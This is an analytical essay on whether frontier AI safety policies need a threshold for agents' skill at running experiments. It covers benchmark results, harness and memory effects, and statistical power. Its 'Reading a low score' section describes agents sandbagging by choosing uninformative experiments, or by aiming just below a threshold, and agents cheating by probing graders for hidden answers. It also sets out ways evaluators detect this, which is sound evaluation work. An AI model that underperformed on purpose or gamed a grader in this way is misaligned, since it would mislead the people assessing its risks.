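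Software can generate any number of hidden causal systems and add variables or noise as agents improve. This should help keep tests difficult, but doesn't guarantee it. ARC-AGI-3 was new in March, and by September a model had almost reached the maximum score under some conditions.

### Reasons to do without one

If skill at experimenting tracks general ability, a threshold for it would add nothing to what developers already know. The best evidence that it does is the rank correlation of 0.89 between scores on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 and on its static predecessor. If this behaved like an ordinary correlation, static scores would account for 0.89², or 79%, of the variation in interactive scores. But among models with the same static score, the standard deviation of interactive scores would still be 46% of that among all models. A developer who relied on the static test would usually be about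 right but occasionally badly wrong. Some of the remaining variation, though, comes from the harness rather than the models.

Existing thresholds may also catch the harm without a new one. Anthropic's doubling test measures the pace of progress, so it covers models that speed up research by experimenting well, writing code faster or doing something else. Hacking tests already require an agent to probe its target. Where a test leaves out experiments, as OpenAI's biology tests did, the developer could add them. This is probably the best argument against a separate threshold, because testing in the dangerous domain doesn't require a theory of how skill carries over from one kind of system to another.

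But it can be hard to tell whether a company has reached a threshold defined by results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the research threshold, although Anthropic had judged that they hadn't. According to Zinner, METR calculated from private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra drew the opposite conclusion from a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

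If a test of a model's ability to experiment were public, anyone could rerun it on a released model. That is an advantage, but a measure that is easy to check is not necessarily a good guide to risk.

Existing thresholds also have gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. But the obvious way to fill that gap is to add a threshold for cyberattacks rather than one for experimenting.

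Success in a toy world may still predict little about success in a real one. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because an evaluation is a kind of experiment, this is some evidence that agents can be good at experiments that software can score and still be poor at designing ones whose value people have to judge.

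The benchmarks also give inconsistent results. GPT-6 Astra did far better than Claude Opus 5.5 at ACED's repair tasks, but the two were almost level on tasks built from real laboratory data. Testers could reduce this problem by using realistic copies of the systems they are worried about, but a test becomes more like an ordinary test for that domain as the copy becomes more realistic.

### What a usable threshold would specify

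Suppose a regulator is worried that an attacker could use an agent to damage a factory whose control system has no public documentation. ACED's failing production systems are a rough stand-in. A hypothetical rule might be that an agent reaches the threshold if it repairs, and correctly explains, at least half of a set of such systems. The regulator would then have to settle several details:

- **Novelty.** Software should generate the systems after the model's training ends and assign causal roles at random, so that the agent can't rely on what it has read.
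- **Budget.** Opus 5.5 did much better in ACED when it could run twice as many experiments, so a success rate means little without a budget.
- **Baselines.** Engineers should attempt the same systems with the same budget, and so should a simple script. If the script does as well as the agent, an attacker doesn't need the agent.
- **Number of systems.** With 54 systems, a score of 56% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The test would need about 260 systems before that margin excluded 50%.
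- **Harness.** The rule should state what the agent can remember, which tools it has and how long it can reason.
- **Consequence.** An agent that reaches the threshold might have to undergo tests on a realistic copy of an industrial control system before its release.

ACED's published results show how much these choices matter.

| Tested | What counts as success | What it can remember | Score | Reaches 50%? |
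|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Fix and explanation | Latest result and its own notes | 43% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fix and explanation | Full history | 56% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fix only | Latest result and its own notes | 53% | Yes |
| Simple script | Fix only | All its data | 51% | Yes |

The first two rows have the same model, systems and number of experiments. Only the memory differs, yet Astra reaches the threshold in just one of them. Part of the difference may be luck, since there was only one run with full history. If the rule counted working fixes alone, Astra would reach the threshold with either kind of memory, but so would a script with no AI model. The regulator would then have to set the bar well above 50%.

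The right harness depends on the harm. An attacker who can run a model with any software will look for whatever works best, so testers should use the strongest harness they can find or build. If people can use the model only through a company's own product, testers could use that product's harness, as long as users can't get around it. Developers could also report scores for a range of harnesses, much as OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 does for reasoning efforts.

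Companies' tests have not always drawn out everything a model can do. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that some of its tests in the first year of the policy lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven company policies covered how to draw out a model's full capabilities.

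A regulator might allow for better harnesses by lowering the bar, say to 35%. Astra would then reach it with either kind of memory. But the right allowance is hard to estimate, because full history helped Astra but not Sol. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its first policy, which called for a safety margin in case models grew sixfold in scale. The company later admitted that it could not confidently predict whether its tests provided that margin.

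Even a well-run repair test might understate this danger, because an agent must find the right setting and roughly the right value to repair a factory, but might need only one setting that makes things worse to damage it.

### Reading a low score

A high score on new systems shows that an agent can experiment well, provided it didn't cheat. A low score may mean that the agent lacks the skill, that the harness was poor, or that the agent deliberately underperformed.

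Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent has a dangerous level of skill. An agent without the skill fails the test 98% of the time, and with a weak harness, even a skilled agent fails half the time. If the agent fails, the developer should conclude that

P(skilled | fail) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 18%

If a skilled agent with a stronger harness failed only 5% of the time, the same result would lower the probability that the tested agent is skilled to 2%. A failed test is therefore reassuring only to the extent that a skilled agent would have been likely to pass it.

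Developers now take deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, seriously. It is one of OpenAI's research categories, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses it in its assessment of weapons risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists the possibility that they are stronger than the company believes as a limitation of that argument.

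Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading a model's reasoning, though this works only while models write down what they are doing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

A test of experimenting gives an agent an unusual way to hide its ability. It can choose uninformative experiments and then draw a perfectly sensible conclusion from poor data. Someone who graded only the conclusion would see an honest failure. Testers could look for this in several ways:

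- They could give the agent good evidence that another learner collected. If it interprets this well but keeps choosing tests that are worse than random ones, it may be holding back, although choosing tests could also be a real weakness.
- They could look for scores below chance. On 100 questions with six options each, an agent that guesses will get five or fewer right less than once in 2,000 attempts. An agent that scores this low probably knows which answers to avoid. A cleverer agent would aim for a score just below the threshold, which this check would miss.
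- They could train a copy of the model on a few records of good experiments. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the skill was already there, but the copy might also have learned it from the records.

Cheating also complicates the score. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on whether cheating counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. In a test of experimenting, counting cheating as either a success or a failure would be misleading. An agent that probes the grader to discover hidden answers breaks the rules of the test, but it also learns how an unfamiliar system works by acting on it. Testers should exclude cheating from the score and report it separately as evidence of the skill.

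### Would it predict risk better than general ability?

General measures already help people judge risk. When METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon for Sol, it used the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Experimenting would deserve its own threshold only if testing for it improved on judgements like this.

To find out whether it did, researchers could give many models a general test, a test of experimenting and a realistic dangerous task, such as attacking a copy of an undocumented network. They could then fit the equation

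y = a + b·g + c·x + error

where y is a model's success at the dangerous task, g is its general score and x is its experimenting score. If c is close to zero, the experimenting score adds nothing to the prediction.

The benefit could be real but hard to detect. Suppose that g and x each have a correlation of 0.8 with y, and a correlation of 0.89 with each other. The general score alone would explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in y. Both scores together would explain

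R² = (0.8² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.89) / (1 − 0.89²) ≈ 68%

Researchers would need about 70 models for an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small, but ARC Prize's list has only 19 entries with scores on both of its tests. Many models are also closely related, so 70 of them might provide less information than 70 independent models would. A fairer test would be to publish predictions for new models before anyone has tried them on the dangerous task.

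These comparisons only observe models that already exist. Researchers could also intervene by giving one model a harness that makes it better at experimenting, then checking whether it becomes better at the dangerous task. The harness might help for another reason, such as giving the model more memory. To help rule this out, researchers could test the same model with a second harness that provides the same memory but lacks the parts that help it plan and check experiments. If only the first harness improved performance on the dangerous task, that would be much stronger evidence than any correlation between scores that experimenting contributes to the danger.

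Researchers would also need to compare when a model family's experimenting score passed the proposed threshold with when those models first succeeded at the dangerous task. They could do this for each family, counting false alarms as well as useful warnings. If both events usually happened in the same month, the measure might still help people interpret other tests, but it would not give them time to prepare.
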